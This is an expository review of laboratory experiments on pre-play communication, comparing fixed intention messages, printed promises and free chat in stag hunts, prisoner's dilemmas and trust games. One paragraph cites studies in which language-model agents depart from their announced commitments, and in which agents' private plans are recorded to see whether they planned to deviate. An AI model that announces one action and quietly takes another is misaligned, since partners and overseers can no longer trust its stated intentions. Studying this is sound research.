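# Fixed intention messages and free conversation as ways to find out why agents fail to cooperate

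## What messages before a game can show about why cooperation failed

In game theory, pre-play communication is an exchange of messages among players before they choose the actions that determine their payoffs. Economists have studied it in laboratories for decades, and researchers now run similar experiments on large language model agents. In some experiments, players choose from a fixed list of messages about what they intend to do, while in others they write whatever they like.

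Fixed intention messages and free conversation can both help explain why cooperation failed. Suppose two players reach an outcome that both like less than another they could have reached. They may have misjudged each other, or one of them may have wanted to exploit the other or may not have understood the game. All these causes can lead to the same payoffs, so an experimenter who sees only the actions often cannot tell them apart. If the players can communicate before the game, the experimenter also sees what they announced, whether they stuck to it and whether communicating helped.

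### The games and the message formats

Three two-player games are common in this research. In each, the players choose without seeing each other's choice.

In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone catches nothing, and either can safely hunt rabbits instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present this dilemma as a choice of effort in a joint enterprise: two hard workers get 7 each, two slackers get 6 each, and a slacker paired with a hard worker gets 8 while the hard worker gets 5. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1; otherwise both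 get nothing.

The games differ in their Nash equilibria, which are pairs of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone. Leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, the stag hunt has two, and both players prefer the one in which they both hunt the stag. The battle of the sexes also has two, but the players disagree about which is better. The prisoner's dilemma has only mutual defection, so the players have no cooperative equilibrium to agree on.

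Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin point out that it can still change what the players earn, because a listener who believes a message may act differently. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore has no reason to send a meaningful one. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a description of people who share a language. They argue that people start from a message's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

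Experimenters can limit what subjects say to different degrees. An intention menu is a fixed list of messages, usually one for each available action. For instance, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had each subject complete the sentence "I INTEND TO CHOOSE" with a 1 or a 2. A bare promise is a single sentence that the experimenter writes, such as "I promise to cooperate", and the sender decides only whether to send it. An expanded menu adds one more kind of message to an intention menu, such as a reason or a statement of how strongly the sender insists.

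In open chat, agents write their own messages in ordinary language, with few or no limits on content. Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, sketches a message in which a stag hunter might say that stag would be best for both players but is risky for both, that the higher payoff still makes it the better bet, and that the writer therefore plans to hunt stag and hopes the other will too. A hunter choosing from a menu of intentions could send only the word "stag", without the reasoning or the hope about the other player.

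### Three causes of failure

Miscoordination occurs when agents would all accept a better joint outcome but fail to reach it because their expectations don't match. For example, a hunter who would gladly join a stag hunt will chase rabbits if they expect their partner to do so. Miscoordination comes from strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other players will do. Deliberate conflict occurs when cooperation fails because at least one agent prefers to defect or exploit the others even when it expects them to cooperate. Incapacity occurs when cooperation fails because an agent misreads the game, the message or the consequences of its action.

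*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws the line between miscoordination and conflict a little differently. It uses "miscoordination" mainly for agents with the same objectives and "conflict" for any cooperation failure among agents with mixed motives. When interpreting messages, it is more useful to ask what an agent would do if it expected cooperation, because a message can change that expectation without changing the payoffs.

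Knowing that a game is a prisoner's dilemma isn't enough to explain why its players failed to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play it for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a coordination game, in that each wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect otherwise. If two such people defect because each suspects the other will, they have miscoordinated, even though the game's stated payoffs are those of a conflict.

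*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) contains a convenient model of incapacity. Its "level-0" player knows which actions exist but not how they lead to payoffs. The player picks an action at random and keeps to it whatever the other player announces. Ellingsen and Östling assume that it announces its pick truthfully, since it has no reason to prefer one message over another. Its actions would therefore always match its announcements, even though it does not understand the game.

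In simple cases, when an experimenter lets players communicate in a game they had been playing in silence, the results should differ depending on which of the three causes made cooperation fail.

| Cause | Message sent | Announcement-action match | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cooperation in a stag hunt; the sender's favourite event in a battle of the sexes | High, if the players believe each other and their announcements agree | Large improvement, unless the announcements clash |
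| Deliberate conflict | Often cooperation, because a false announcement is free and may work | Low after announced cooperation | Little or none |
| Incapacity | Unrelated to the payoffs | Erratic, or high for an agent that carries out an arbitrary plan | Little, and no sensible response to the other's message |

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) shows how much the first two rows can differ. In its experiment, one player in each pair marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, where B was the cooperative action. In the stag hunt, 95% of senders announced cooperation, and 94% of those cooperated. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairings, compared with 16% in sessions without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders announced cooperation, but only 7 of those 71 cooperated.

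The other 19 senders in the prisoner's dilemma announced defection, and 17 of them did defect. An average over all announcements would mix these 17 with the senders who kept a promise to cooperate, so the match between announcement and action is worth computing separately for each announced action. The 64 senders who broke a promise to cooperate were not necessarily trying to exploit the receiver. More than nine in ten receivers defected after hearing a promise, so a sender who expected this had a defensive reason to defect too.

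### When an announcement is credible

Farrell and Rabin use two properties to judge whether a receiver should believe an announcement. An announcement is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

In the easiest case, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and can choose from three equally good restaurants. Susan names one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too, so her announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because she would not want him to believe it if she were going somewhere else. Roberto therefore has good reason to trust her.

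In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of high effort has neither property. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she earns more by slacking even if he believes her. In the battle of the sexes, each announcement on its own has both properties. But if both players speak at once and each names their own favourite event, the two credible announcements contradict each other. Farrell (1987) showed that cheap talk in games with such payoffs brings partial coordination, but cannot bring complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

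The stag hunt is the hard case, because there an announcement can have one property without the other.

### Aumann's example

The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the version that Farrell and Rabin discuss, two hunters get 9 each if both cooperate by hunting stag and 7 each if both play safe by hunting rabbits. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets 0 and the safe player gets 8, having no competition for the rabbits. Suppose one of them can announce "I plan to hunt stag". The sender's payoffs are these:

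| What the sender really plans | Receiver cooperates | Receiver plays safe | Sender's gain from persuading the receiver to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cooperate | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| To play safe | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A sender who plans to cooperate wants the receiver to cooperate. So does a sender who plans to play safe, because that sender gets 8 if the receiver cooperates and 7 otherwise. The gain is only 1, but sending the message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, so both kinds of sender announce cooperation. Clark and colleagues describe the receiver's likely reaction as "He would say that anyway." A receiver who has thought this through can't tell from the message which kind of sender sent it.

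Cooperating is the receiver's better choice only if the sender is very likely to cooperate too. Let *p* be the probability that the sender cooperates. Cooperating earns the receiver 9*p* on average, while playing safe earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Cooperating is better only if 9*p* > 7 + *p*, which means *p* > 7/8. If the announcement carries no information, a receiver who started with *p* = 1/2 still has *p* = 1/2 and plays safe.

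Yet the announcement is self-committing, because a sender who thinks the receiver believes it gets 9 by cooperating and only 8 by playing safe. A player who falsely announces cooperation in Aumann's example is cautious and wants some protection against risk, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player gains most by betraying a partner who cooperates.

Not everyone accepts Aumann's conclusion. Charness quotes Farrell's 1988 reply that the argument is compelling if a player chooses a move before choosing a message, but that matters are less clear if the message comes first. A sender who has not yet chosen a move and expects to be believed does best to announce cooperation and then cooperate. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to cooperate in hunting the stag. Crawford objects that Aumann assumes the players'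 beliefs are focused on one particular equilibrium, when the whole problem is their uncertainty about which one they will play. He also objects that Aumann limits the players to a fixed list of stated intentions, when they would plainly gain from a fuller discussion.

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument by changing a few payoffs. In both of their main games, mutual cooperation paid 1,000 points each and a lone cooperator got nothing. In one game the safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a safe player had nothing to gain from falsely announcing cooperation. In the other it paid 700 if both played safe and 900 against a cooperator, which gave a safe player the incentive to mislead that Aumann described. Without messages, play in the two games did not differ significantly. When subjects could choose an intention message from a menu, those who announced cooperation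 carried it out 87% of the time in the game without the incentive and 45% of the time in the game with it. This strongly supports Aumann's argument about the message's credibility, though the menu still raised cooperation somewhat in the game with the incentive.

The 45% is more likely to reflect distrust, and therefore miscoordination, than deliberate conflict. A subject who expected the partner to cooperate would have earned 1,000 points by cooperating and only 900 by playing safe, so a subject who cared about points had no motive to exploit the partner. Without the payoffs, an intention menu cannot separate the two causes here, because announcing cooperation and then breaking one's word looks like deliberate conflict.

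The messages players received also help explain why some announced cooperation and then played safe. In the game without Aumann's incentive, 75% of these players had just seen their partner announce the safe action and were adjusting to that news. In the game with the incentive, the share was 26%, so most of them switched after their partner had also announced cooperation.

### What the experimenter can observe

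A channel gives an experimenter three things to look at: the outcome, the announcement-action match and the content of the messages.

With any message format, researchers can compare outcomes with those of players who play the same game in silence. An improvement suggests that expectations were part of the problem, but it may have another cause. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the strategic content of a message and the mere presence of generic text as separate possible causes of a change in a language model's behaviour. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using a control message with no strategic content. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because players may have ignored the messages, wanted to defect or not understood the game. Clark and colleagues addressed the last possibility by requiring every subject to pass a quiz on the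 rules before play began.

Experimenters can most easily compare stated intentions with actions when every sender picks an intended action from a menu. If the only message available is a promise, they can make this comparison only for players who send it, and withholding it could reflect honesty, caution or indifference. In open chat, someone must first decide whether a message states an intention at all.

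Even a clear mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does is not enough to show why it deviated. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine language models departed from their public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters had assigned those announcements, and most of the models showed no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded each agent's private plan as well as its announcement, so researchers can check whether the agent had already planned to deviate.

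Content comes mainly from open chat, where a player can write that stag seems too risky, ask for reassurance, propose taking turns or threaten to retaliate. An expanded menu of fixed messages captures one of these elements, which the experimenter has to choose in advance. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Agranov describes a trade-off between natural, rich messages and ones that are easy to analyse, though which format provides more usable information depends on the test.

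The message format also affects whether people cooperate. Agranov reports that stated intentions alone are often enough to bring people to the efficient result in a two-player stag hunt. In social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, stated intentions have little or no effect, while free-form messages and face-to-face talk raise cooperation. An experimenter who tried only a menu of intentions in a prisoner's dilemma and saw no change could easily blame fixed preferences for a failure that a conversation would have prevented.

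## Announced intentions and open chat in coordination games

Both players in a stag hunt like the same outcome best, and in many experiments a plain statement of intention was nearly enough for them to reach it. But in the stag hunts Dugar and Shahriar (2018) ran for *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, subjects who chose their message from a menu of intentions did no better than subjects who played in silence. Subjects who could write whatever they liked did better.

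A fixed preference for the safe action probably doesn't explain why the message menu failed, because people played differently when they could chat, even though the payoffs were the same. They apparently needed something from each other's messages that a stated intention didn't give them.

### What a reason adds

Most of the messages in Dugar and Shahriar's chat treatment stressed a reason for choosing the efficient action. To test whether the fixed menu had failed because it lacked a reason, Dugar and Shahriar ran one more treatment, adding a message that gave one to the usual message about intentions. This expanded menu worked as well as open chat. People did not need to write their own messages, or to greet, joke or ask questions, as long as they could send a reason.

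Both players can already read the payoffs, but a reason may still help by showing the receiver something about the sender. A hunter who reads "I intend to hunt stag" doesn't know how firm the intention is. The sender may have picked the message without much thought, and may go back to rabbits at the first doubt about the receiver. If the sender adds that both hunters earn most by hunting stag, the receiver learns that the sender has noticed this and regards it as grounds for acting.

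A small gain in confidence can be enough to make a receiver cooperate. In Aumann's example, where the threshold for cooperating was 7/8, a receiver who thinks the sender is 80% likely to cooperate plays safe, because the expected payoff is 7.8 from playing safe and 7.2 from cooperating. At 90%, the receiver cooperates, because cooperating yields an expected 8.1 and playing safe 7.9. A reason that moved many receivers from 80% to 90% would therefore have a large effect on their behavior.

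But a reason might also work by explaining the game. "We both earn most if we both choose stag" is useful to someone who has misread the payoff table, and in that case the original failure was partly incapacity. An experimenter could check this by showing each player the same sentence privately in the instructions, with no sender. The sentence should still help there if it works by explaining the game, but if it works by revealing something about the partner, it should help only when the partner has chosen to send it.

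The success of the expanded menu is also weak evidence of why any particular person cooperated. A player who cares only about money and a player who wants the partner to do well can send the same reason, because the efficient outcome serves both aims. Even a cautious player who plans to play safe can send it, since a reason costs no more to send than a stated intention. Dugar and Shahriar's result does show that many people who failed to cooperate when they had only the bare menu would have cooperated after a better message. This suggests that they failed because of miscoordination, perhaps with some confusion, rather than deliberate conflict.

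### Who yields when two announcements clash

Wang and Houser (2019), in *Demanding or deferring?*, started from earlier findings that natural language coordinates people better than signals of intention do. They proposed that natural language also conveys attitude, which they define as the strength of the sender's desire to have the message followed.

Attitude matters when two announcements contradict each other. Suppose two friends want to eat together, like two restaurants equally and text each other at the same moment. One names the Italian restaurant and the other names the Thai one. Each then has to decide whether to stick or switch, and if both make the same choice, they eat apart. An intention menu doesn't help, because the two messages have equal weight. But if one friend wrote "Definitely Italian!" and the other wrote "Thai maybe, but I don't mind", both can see who will give way.

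A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Friends who choose at random without talking meet half the time. Suppose instead that each first names a restaurant at random. If they name the same one, they go there, and if they clash, each chooses at random again. They agree half the time and meet by chance after half of the clashes, so they meet 3/4 of the time. Now suppose that each friend also sounds either firm or flexible, again at random, and that a flexible friend yields to a firm one. Half of the clashes are then between a firm friend and a flexible one, who always meet. The total rises to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 7/8. The remaining failures all come from clashes in which both friends sounded firm or both sounded flexible.

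Real players don't choose at random, but Wang and Houser found the elements of this explanation in their experiment. Free-form messages contained both intentions and attitudes, readers considered both when they chose, and expressing attitudes significantly improved coordination. The players in this game did not disagree about which outcome was better. According to Agranov's survey, they coordinated as well with a fixed menu covering both intentions and attitudes as with free-form messages, but less well with a menu covering only one.

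*Demanding or Deferring?* (Wang and Houser, 2015), an earlier version of the work, describes experiments in the United States and China. Women were more likely than men to send demanding messages, while men's messages focused more on the outcome. Men and women were equally good at recognising and responding to intentions and attitudes, so they seem to have shared an understanding of what a demanding message meant.

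Attitude and intention are different kinds of information. Ellingsen and Östling distinguish messages like "I plan to play..." from requests like "I want you to play...", and point out that a request may reveal nothing about what the sender will do. It could still work if the sender expects the receiver to comply. An emphatic message is partly such a request. When both restaurants are equally good, the receiver loses nothing by complying, and neither friend has a reason to exaggerate.

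In a battle of the sexes, the player who yields gets the outcome they like less, so both players have a reason to sound firm. If both do, they can no longer use attitude to decide who should yield. Wang and Houser's result therefore might not carry over to games where the players want different outcomes. Researchers also can't infer a motive from attitude, because a player who sends a demanding message may really prefer that option, hate giving in or just want the matter settled.

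Experimenters can also remove the clash by letting only one player speak. Agranov reports that in a 1989 battle-of-the-sexes experiment by Russell Cooper and co-authors, 48% of pairs coordinated without messages. When both players could announce an intention, 55% did, and when only one could, 95% did. Players could also stay silent. According to Ellingsen and Östling, 27% did so when both could speak, compared with 5% when only one could. Some may have stayed silent to defer to their partners, since the permitted messages gave them no other way to do so.

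One speaker isn't always enough, though. In the game of chicken, each player would like to defect while the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, let one randomly chosen player in each pair announce an action. The share of pairs that reached an equilibrium, where exactly one player cooperates, rose only from 48% to 53%. When a speaker announces cooperation, the partner's best response is to defect, but the speaker would prefer the partner to cooperate, because the speaker gets 70 if both cooperate and 50 if the partner defects.

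### Adding one kind of message at a time

Dugar and Shahriar used much the same method as Wang and Houser. The experimenter has some people play with a menu of intention messages and others with open chat, and checks that those with chat do better. The experimenter then reads the chat for content that the menu left out, adds one kind of that content to the menu as a fixed message, and runs the game again with new players.

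Let *M* be the rate of efficient play with the intention menu, *C* the rate with chat and *E* the rate with the expanded menu. The share of the gap that the added message closes is

(*E* − *M*) / (*C* − *M*).

If, for example, 40% of pairs reached the efficient outcome with the menu, 80% with chat and 76% with the expanded menu, the added message would have closed nine tenths of the gap between the menu and chat. Giving a reason closed essentially all of the gap in Dugar and Shahriar's stag hunts, and expressing an attitude did so in Wang and Houser's coordination game.

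Comparing people who gave reasons in chat with people who didn't can mislead, because those who give reasons may be the ones who would have cooperated anyway. An expanded menu avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter decides which groups can send a reason at all. The comparison should then be between whole groups, including the people who had the new message available and didn't use it, because comparing only senders with non-senders would bring the problem back.

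Someone also has to decide what counts as a reason or a demanding tone. Houser and Xiao (2025) note in *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game* that researchers must classify messages before they can ask whether one type, such as a promise, affects decisions differently from another. If the categories are poor, the experimenter may add the wrong message to the menu and conclude that content doesn't matter.

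Chat may differ from a menu in the number of rounds as well as in content, because it often lets people reply. Farrell's analysis of the battle of the sexes, as Ellingsen and Östling summarise it, implies that players earn more with each extra round of messages. If an expanded menu with only one exchange works as well as a chat with several, the extra rounds weren't necessary in that game. If it works less well, the experimenter should try more rounds before adding more kinds of message.

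Adding one message to a fixed menu may close the whole gap in cooperation between fixed messages and free conversation, but a different message might close it too. In a stag hunt, a nervous partner might be reassured by a reason or by an emphatic "I am definitely choosing stag". If each closed the gap when added alone, neither would be necessary. The common element would be reassurance, which people can give in several ways. To test this, an experimenter needs a separate menu for each kind of message and preferably a third that contains both.

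### When stated intentions are enough

Dugar and Shahriar's menu failed in a type of game where similar menus have often worked. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared play with no messages, with one sender and with two senders. One of its games was the stag hunt that Clark and colleagues later used as their game without an incentive to mislead. Charness reports that over the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs reached the efficient outcome without messages, 53% did with one sender and 90% did with two.

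Later experimenters varied the payoffs and the number of senders. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which one sender did better than two, in a stag hunt with somewhat different relative payoffs. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) ran all three conditions in two games. One game gave the players equal payoffs, while in the other only one player gained from the efficient outcome.

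The table shows the share of pairs that reached the efficient outcome in these experiments, all of which used intention menus. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Silence | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, safe action always pays 800 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe action always pays 800 | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe player gains if the partner cooperates | – | – | 19% |
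| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |
| Charness, three games like Aumann's | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, payoffs of Cooper and colleagues | – | 72% | – |
| Charness, payoffs of Clark's game with an incentive to mislead | – | 84% | – |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, unequal payoffs | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Intention menus helped in every row of the table that allows a comparison with silence, but the size of the effect varies greatly. It may depend on how risky it is to cooperate, whether a cautious player has a reason to mislead, and how many players speak.

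Risk alone only partly explains why players fail to cooperate. Charness varied the payoff to a lone cooperator across three games. In the mildest game, cooperating was worthwhile for a player who thought the partner would cooperate with a probability above 2/3. In the riskiest, the threshold was 7/8. Without messages, the share of cooperative choices fell from 40% in the mildest game to 29% in the riskiest. When one player sent a message, the share was between 90% and 92% in all three games. Players without messages also became more cautious with experience, and their cooperation fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two. Announcements seem to have kept cooperation high despite the extra risk and prevented the gradual loss of confidence.

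Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt fits this pattern. Its threshold was 3/4, and a player who chose the safe action got 55 whatever the partner did. When one player in each pair sent a message, the share of pairs choosing the same action rose from 51% to 84%.

The two results from Clark and colleagues show that the incentive to mislead had a strong effect when both players communicated. The effect remains among pairs in which both players announced cooperation. Charness notes that players in these pairs cooperated 96% of the time without the incentive and 50% of the time with it.

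The incentive did much less damage, though, when Charness reran both sets of payoffs with a single sender. The game with the incentive had efficient outcomes 84% of the time, compared with 72% in the other game. The gap came mainly from what senders announced. All 120 senders announced cooperation in the game with the incentive. In the other game, where senders had nothing to gain by hiding a plan to play safe, 20 of 120 announced the safe action. After an announcement of cooperation, the rates of efficient outcomes were nearly the same, 84% with the incentive and 86% without it.

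Charness's data also show that Aumann was right about cautious senders. In the rerun without the incentive, only 3 of the 23 senders who played safe had falsely announced cooperation. With the incentive, all 13 had done so in the rerun, and 19 of 30 in Charness's own three games. But cautious senders were uncommon. Only 19 of the 315 announcements of cooperation in those three games were false, so a receiver who believed them usually did well. An announcement can be useful to the receiver even when every cautious sender would lie, as long as few senders are cautious.

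The number of senders therefore seems to matter, but experiments conflict on whether one or two is better. Ellingsen and Östling give a reason to prefer two. A single sender hears nothing from the partner and has to guess how the partner will react. In their model, a sender who expects the partner to choose at random therefore announces and plays the safe action. When both players send messages, such a person also hears an announcement and can cooperate in response. The results of Cooper and colleagues fit this account, but those of Burton and co-authors and of Agranov contradict it.

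The messages in Agranov's study suggest why letting a second player speak can do harm. In the game with equal payoffs, 92% of single senders announced cooperation, and in at least 98% of cases both players then did what the message indicated. When both players spoke, both announced cooperation in only 62% of pairs. Players cooperated only if both had announced it, so either player could in effect prevent cooperation by announcing the safe action. Since 51% of all pairs reached the efficient outcome, roughly four in five of the pairs with two cooperative announcements must have done so. Most of the pairs that failed were therefore ones in which at least one player had announced the safe action. In the rest, both had announced cooperation but at least one didn't follow through.

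Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret when cautious players have a reason to mislead. A player then has to judge whether the partner's message is sincere and whether the partner believes the player's message. That would explain why two-way messages worked well with the payoffs of Cooper and colleagues, where a cautious player gains nothing by lying, and badly in Clark's game where such a player does gain. The evidence is only suggestive, because Charness's subjects marked their intentions on paper, came from a different population and may have had different beliefs about each other.

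Chance may also account for some of the differences. Players in these experiments meet new partners from the same group each round, so a group that coordinates badly at first can keep doing so. Ellingsen and Östling note that behaviour varied substantially between sessions in both experiments they cite as comparing one sender with two. Agranov had only about 20 participants in each condition. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between laboratories therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but the difference between 19% and 84% would be hard to attribute to chance.

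Another treatment by Charness shows that a message menu can lose its effect even when the payoffs, wording and number of senders stay the same. Senders had to choose their action before their message, and receivers knew this. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument would be compelling under these conditions. Senders still announced cooperation 82% of the time, but only 57% of those who did so had chosen to cooperate. Only 38% of all pairs reached the efficient outcome, which was not significantly higher than the rate without messages by the most cautious statistical test.

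The six groups of six people behaved very differently, which the average does not show. In two groups nearly everyone cooperated, in two nearly everyone soon played safe, and in the other two behaviour was still mixed after ten rounds. In one group all 60 choices that followed a cooperative announcement were cooperative, while in another only 3 of 46 were. Every group had the same menu and payoffs, so the differences probably came from what people had learned to expect of each other, as one would expect of miscoordination.

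These results help put Dugar and Shahriar's finding in context. Fixed intention messages work well when listeners have grounds to believe them, and a reason may supply those grounds when the situation doesn't. If so, adding a reason should help most where bare announcements leave a lot of doubt, as in Clark's game with two senders and an incentive to mislead. It can't add much in a game like Agranov's with equal payoffs and one sender, where 90% of pairs already succeed. The effect of messages also depends on the game. Charness, Feri and colleagues found in *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering* that simple letter messages worked well in a standard stag hunt but had little effect in a harder version played on a network.

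In Agranov's game with unequal payoffs, the fixed messages alone give a good idea of why players failed to cooperate. The efficient outcome paid the pair the same total as in the game with equal payoffs, but one player gained nothing by moving to it from the safe outcome. Efficient play rose from 2% without messages to only 27% when one player could send a message and 28% when both could. The main problem was that senders announced cooperation much less often than in the game with equal payoffs. Players who had nothing to gain announced it 48% of the time, and players who would have profited announced it only 38% of the time. Broken promises mattered less, because after a single message both players took the indicated actions at least 80% of the time.

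So these pairs mostly agreed to play safe and then did so. Agranov's explanation is that they had taken the inequality to heart. The low figure for the players who stood to profit fits this, since self-interest alone would have led them to propose the efficient outcome more often than their partners did. They may have thought the proposal unfair, or expected their partners to reject it. A fixed menu can't show which, because the sender can't mention fairness or ask what the partner would accept. Agranov suggests testing next whether free-form messages can reduce the effect of the unequal payoffs.

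## A one-line promise and a free message in a trust game

In a stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too, but in a trust game, one player has to rely on another who earns more by not cooperating. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let the second player write a free-form message before the game, and cooperation rose sharply. When they later replaced this message with a printed promise, cooperation was only slightly higher than with no message.

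### The game

The first player chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and pays both players $5. If the first player chooses In, the second player decides whether to roll a die. Not rolling pays the second player $14 and the first player nothing. Rolling pays the second player $10 whatever the die shows, and pays the first player $12 unless it shows a one, in which case the first player gets nothing.

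Two players who care only about money end up with $5 each, because the first player can foresee that the second would take the $14. If they chose In and Roll, each would get $10 on average. Because of the die, a first player who ends up with nothing can't tell betrayal from an unlucky roll. Economists call this hidden action. An employer faces it when a project fails and nobody can say how hard the employee worked.

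If the first player thinks the second will roll with probability *q*, In is worth 10*q* dollars on average. A first player who doesn't mind risk should therefore choose In when *q* is above 1/2.

Second players chose on the assumption that the first player had chosen In, which makes their reasons for not cooperating easier to identify. Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may only fear that their partner will defect, but a second player who declines to roll has nothing to fear from the first player. If they understand the game, they are deliberately taking the $14. A first player who chooses Out probably doubts the second player or dislikes the risk.

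### Three treatments

Each pair of anonymous partners played the game once, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In one treatment, nobody could send a message. In another, each second player got a blank sheet and could write anything to the first player or decline to write. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, added a third treatment, in which each second player received a blank sheet and a sheet that read "I promise to choose Roll", and passed one of them to the first player.

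| | No message | Printed promise | Free message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player chose In | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 31 of 42 (73.8%) |
| Second player chose Roll | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 28 of 48 (58.3%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| In and Roll | 24.7% (calculated) | 14 of 48 (29.2%) | 21 of 42 (50.0%) |

Charness and Dufwenberg calculated the 24.7% by multiplying the two separate rates, 55.6% and 44.4%. This gives the rate expected from random pairing, which they used because nothing links the choices of two strangers who exchange no messages. Of the 45 actual pairs, 9 (20%) reached In and Roll. The printed promise added 4.5 percentage points to the calculated rate and 9.2 to the observed one, so its apparent benefit depends on the baseline, but neither difference is statistically significant.

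Free messages produced more joint cooperation than silence (*p* = 0.015) and more than the printed promise (*p* = 0.044). Most of the gap between the two message formats came from the first players, who chose In significantly more often when their partners could write freely (*p* = 0.034). Second players also rolled somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Free messages still helped when Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff for Out to $7 each. Joint cooperation was 8% without messages and 31% with them. But the benefit depended on who wrote the message. In the $5 game, only 26% of pairs reached In and Roll when the first player wrote to the second.

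### What happened after a promise

With the printed sheets, 41 of 48 second players promised to roll. With free messages, only 24 of 42 did, probably because they had to come up with the promise themselves.

| After a promise | Printed | In a free message |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose In | 23 of 41 (56%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Second player kept the promise | 25 of 41 (61%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
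| First players' average guess of the share of second players who rolled | 49.7% | 65.8% |

The difference in trust is large and statistically clear. The difference in promise-keeping is not (*p* = 0.125, in a one-tailed test).

The first players' guesses about how many second players would roll help explain why so many of them ignored the printed promise. Those who received it guessed 49.7% on average, which is almost exactly the point at which choosing In stops being worth the risk and barely higher than the 48.1% guessed by those who received a blank sheet. Both groups were too pessimistic, since 58% of second players in the printed-promise treatment rolled. Those who received a promise in a free message guessed 65.8%, very close to the true rate of 67% in their treatment.

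Charness and Dufwenberg also published every message from the $5 game, so readers can check whether a promise in the writer's own words was enough. Seven of the 24 promises came with little more than a request to choose In or a phrase such as "You have my word". Five of the seven first players who received them chose In. The other 17 promises came with something more, usually a comment on the odds or on how both players would gain, and all 17 first players who received them chose In. The second players kept their promises at about the same rate in both groups, 5 of 7 and 13 of 17.

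These numbers are very small, but they fit Dugar and Shahriar's finding that a fixed menu worked as well as chat when it included a reason. An experimenter could test this in the trust game by printing a reason under the promise. If trust rose to the level of the free-message treatment, the promise alone would have fallen short because it lacked a reason rather than because it wasn't in the partner's own words.

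The messages also contain evidence of incapacity that the printed sheet could not have produced. One second player offered to take the $14 first and roll in every later round, although the game had only one round. The first player stayed out, and the second player chose Roll after all. Another second player wrote that not rolling would leave both players with less profit, though this was false for the writer, and then didn't roll.

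### Guilt and the cost of lying

One explanation for why people give up $4 to keep a promise to a stranger is guilt aversion, the tendency to feel bad about giving others less than they expected. Let *t* be the probability that the second player thinks the first player assigns to Roll. The second player then thinks the first player expects 10*t* dollars from In, and the first player gets nothing if the second player doesn't roll. If *g* measures the second player's sensitivity to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10*gt* to the second player and rolling is worth 10, so the second player rolls if 10*gt* is greater than 4.

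A promise can therefore work by raising expectations. If a second player with *g* = 0.7 thinks the first player puts the chance of Roll at 50%, their guilt is worth $3.50 and they take the $14. At 66%, it is worth $4.62 and they roll. The first players' average guesses after the two kinds of promise were close to these percentages, so a modest change in expectations could have changed some people's choices.

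The other explanation is lying aversion, which in its simplest form is a fixed cost of saying something false. A second player who has promised to roll does so if that cost is more than $4, regardless of what the first player expects or who wrote the promise. On this account, people should keep printed and handwritten promises equally often, and first players who understand this should trust both equally.

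Second players who rolled tended to think that first players expected them to, as guilt aversion predicts. Those who rolled in the free-message treatment put that expectation at 73% on average, compared with 45% for those who didn't. With the printed promise, the figures were much closer, at 59% and 51%. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded in 2008 that the evidence mainly favoured guilt aversion, but in its abstract, the published article, *Bare promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010), reported only limited support for either explanation.

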